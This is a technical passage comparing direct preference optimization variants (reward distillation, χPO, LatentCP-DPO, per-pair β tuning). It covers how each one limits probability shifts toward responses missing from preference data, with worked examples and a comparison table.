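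The experiments deliberately introduced a length bias into the preference data. An "oracle" reward model, which somewhat favors long summaries, relabeled the pairs of Reddit summaries and later scored the final models. The experiments used 30,000 of these pairs, selected so that the longer summary won a set share of the time, from 20% to 80%. When the longer summary won half the time or less, all the distillation methods beat DPO and IPO, and an ensemble of five reward models, trained on subsets with different length biases, generally did best. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, distilling a single reward model worked best.

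For each small batch of examples, the ensemble method trains the policy toward the reward model it currently matches best. Fisch and colleagues also checked which model matched best on individual examples. When the training pairs favored short summaries, the best match was often a model that favored long ones, which may explain the ensemble's success. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence about misleading labels rather than missing comparisons. DPO with the forward KL term, the method closest to the tie-breaking calculation, had no advantage over the distillation methods.

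On a dialogue dataset without an added bias, the ensemble improved only slightly on DPO. It won 65.8% of comparisons with the fine-tuned starting model, while DPO won 64.2%. Against DPO itself, it won 49.7% of comparisons and lost 46.9%. Fisch and colleagues note that two other groups had independently proposed the same squared loss and found it effective, one of them with fresh samples.

### When a KL penalty is too weak

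RLHF's KL penalty grows slowly, so a small error in the reward can change a response's probability enormously. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add a $\chi^2$ divergence, which grows with the square of the probability ratio:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

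Let $w$ be the ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$r(y) = \beta\,(w + \log w) + \text{constant}$$

Under KL alone, the right side would contain only $\log w$. When $w$ is large, the new term dominates, so the ratio grows roughly in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially.

The reference policy in the earlier example gives bad answers 1% of the time, and the reward model scores them one point too high. At $\beta = 0.1$, bad answers appear 99.6% of the time with the KL penalty alone. With the $\chi^2$ term, $w$ is about 8.7 for the bad answers, so they appear 8.7% of the time. If a string is almost impossible under the reference policy but scores two points above everything else, its probability rises by a factor of about 18 with the $\chi^2$ term, compared with 485 million under KL alone.

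The same limit applies when the reward model is right and those rare answers really are better. The policy still gives them only 8.7% of the time. To raise that to 99%, developers would have to lower $\beta$ to about 0.009, and a reward model error of the same size would then have the same effect.

The constant cancels between two responses to the same prompt, so this objective doesn't need a reward model either. The resulting method, $\chi^2$-preference optimization (χPO), replaces $\log w$ with $w + \log w in the DPO margin. But the new loss still depends only on the compared responses. In the running example, the policies $(0.7999, 0.0001, 0.2)$ and $(0.01, 0.00000017, 0.99)$ both minimize it exactly. The ratio between the probabilities of responses 1 and 2 now varies across solutions, but the loss still doesn't determine the probability of response 3.

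The guarantee therefore needs more than the new loss. Huang, Zhan and colleagues assume that both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, that the set of candidate policies $\Pi$ includes the optimum, and that implicit rewards stay within a fixed range. For a target policy $\pi^*$, they measure coverage by

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

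With a suitable $\beta$, the learned policy's average reward falls short of the target policy's by at most order $\sqrt{C\log|\Pi|/n}$, where $n$ is the number of pairs and the omitted factors depend on the range of the rewards. The data needs to cover only the target policy well, while DPO's guarantees require good coverage of every candidate policy.

Much of χPO's protection comes from limiting implicit rewards to a bounded range. If the reference gives a response a probability of $10^{-10}$ and the policy gives it 0.99, the implicit reward at $\beta = 0.1$ is 2.3 under DPO but about a billion under χPO. A limit that would barely restrict DPO therefore excludes such policies from χPO. It doesn't exclude policies that favor response 3 in the running example, because the reference gives that response a probability of 0.2. Preventing the shift to response 3 requires enough samples for it to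 appear in the comparisons.

For long responses, the bound is useful only when the target stays fairly close to the reference. $C$ is 2 if the target writes only the better half of what the reference writes, but $5 \times 10^{16}$ if it always writes one particular summary that has a probability of $2 \times 10^{-17}$ under the reference.

### Using responses without labels

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, apply pessimism to unlabeled pairs. They first train an ordinary DPO policy on part of the labeled data. They use the rest to calibrate how often that policy's preference predictions are wrong. This step uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that outputs a set of plausible answers with a chosen error rate. From each set, they work out which reward differences are plausible. They then train the final policy on separate prompts and candidate responses, maximizing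 its expected log-likelihood under the worst plausible preferences.

If either response in a pair could plausibly win, the procedure allows any reward difference between them. The worst case for a policy with margin $m$ is then $\log\sigma(-|m|)$, which is highest at $m = 0$. So training pulls the ratio of the two probabilities back to the reference policy's ratio, as Guo and colleagues' label-free term does.

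If only one response could plausibly win, training increases its margin over the other response only up to a finite value. With an error rate of 10% for the reward differences and 2% for the prediction sets, the lowest plausible chance that this response wins is 80%, and the best margin is $\log 4$, or 1.39.

In the running example, an unlabeled pair of responses 1 and 3 would link response 3 to the others. If the calibration assigns each an equal chance of being better, training on the pair moves their probabilities back to the reference ratio of 2 to 1. Since response 2 has almost no probability, response 3 gets about one third. This method can therefore constrain responses that no annotator has seen, but only if developers include them among the candidates.

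When the preference model is correct, the uncertainty sets miss the true reward difference at most 10% of the time at the chosen rate. This guarantee holds on average over pairs like those in the calibration data. It doesn't cover pairs with text that only the trained policy would write, where a shift would matter most. Liu and colleagues also prove that the sets can introduce a bias that no amount of unlabeled data removes.

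The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, trained on rankings of six responses. At the same coverage, the final policy's prediction sets for rankings were 2.8% smaller than ordinary DPO's. The policy chose the better response of a pair 66.6% of the time, against 66.5% for DPO. These small gains are in ranking given responses, and a policy that ranks well can still write poor text.

Some recent methods address a different problem, despite their names. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) sets a separate $\beta$ for each pair. The method uses outputs that DPO already computes to estimate whether a slightly larger or smaller $\beta$ would better separate the winner from the loser. The paper reports better chat benchmark scores than most other direct alignment algorithms, and a better trade-off between quality and drift than Gorbatovski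 and colleagues' updated reference policy. But $\beta$ still acts only through the margins of compared responses, so the method doesn't restore the KL penalty on all other responses.

*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) uses "OOD" for changes in the mix of user groups, in the prompts and in people's preferences, but keeps the distribution of response pairs fixed. Its convergence theorem also assumes that the compared pairs vary in every direction of the model's feature space. This assumption makes the loss strictly convex, which rules out the flat directions discussed here.

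### Choosing between the methods

| Addition | Effect on unseen responses | What it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's likelihood | Lowers all of them | A tuned weight | Good alternatives become less likely |
| DPO-Positive | Little, for long responses | A tuned weight | Blocks changes that lower any winner |
| Less weight on the loser | Lowers them, often weakly | A factor or threshold | Less separation between winner and loser |
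| Forward KL | Keeps them near the reference | Samples from the reference | Weaker preferences, and bad responses stay too |
| Reward distillation | Follows the scores, if the pairs include them | A reward model and unlabeled responses | Copies the reward model's errors |
| χPO | Limits large increases, if implicit rewards are bounded | Pairs from the reference and a tuned $\beta$ | Limits large improvements too |
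| LatentCP-DPO | Keeps uncertain candidates near the reference | Held-out labels and unlabeled responses | Smaller margins and a lasting bias |

Some of these methods have more independent evidence than others. Several groups have used the likelihood term and the distillation loss, and Mouiche and Bahi tested IPO, Cal-DPO and DPO-Shift, which other researchers had proposed. The results for Gate-DPO and LatentCP-DPO come from the papers that introduced them. Few of the experiments involved sampling text to check whether bad responses of a kind missing from the pairs had become more common, as Razin and colleagues did with refusals.

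Until someone runs that test on all of them, the choice depends mostly on the task. If a prompt has many good answers and the reference policy already writes mostly good ones, forward KL preserves them, while a strong likelihood term would suppress most of them. If the reference often complies with dangerous requests, forward KL preserves that behavior too, so a likelihood term on refusals works better. Most of the unseen responses it suppresses are ones developers want to remove.
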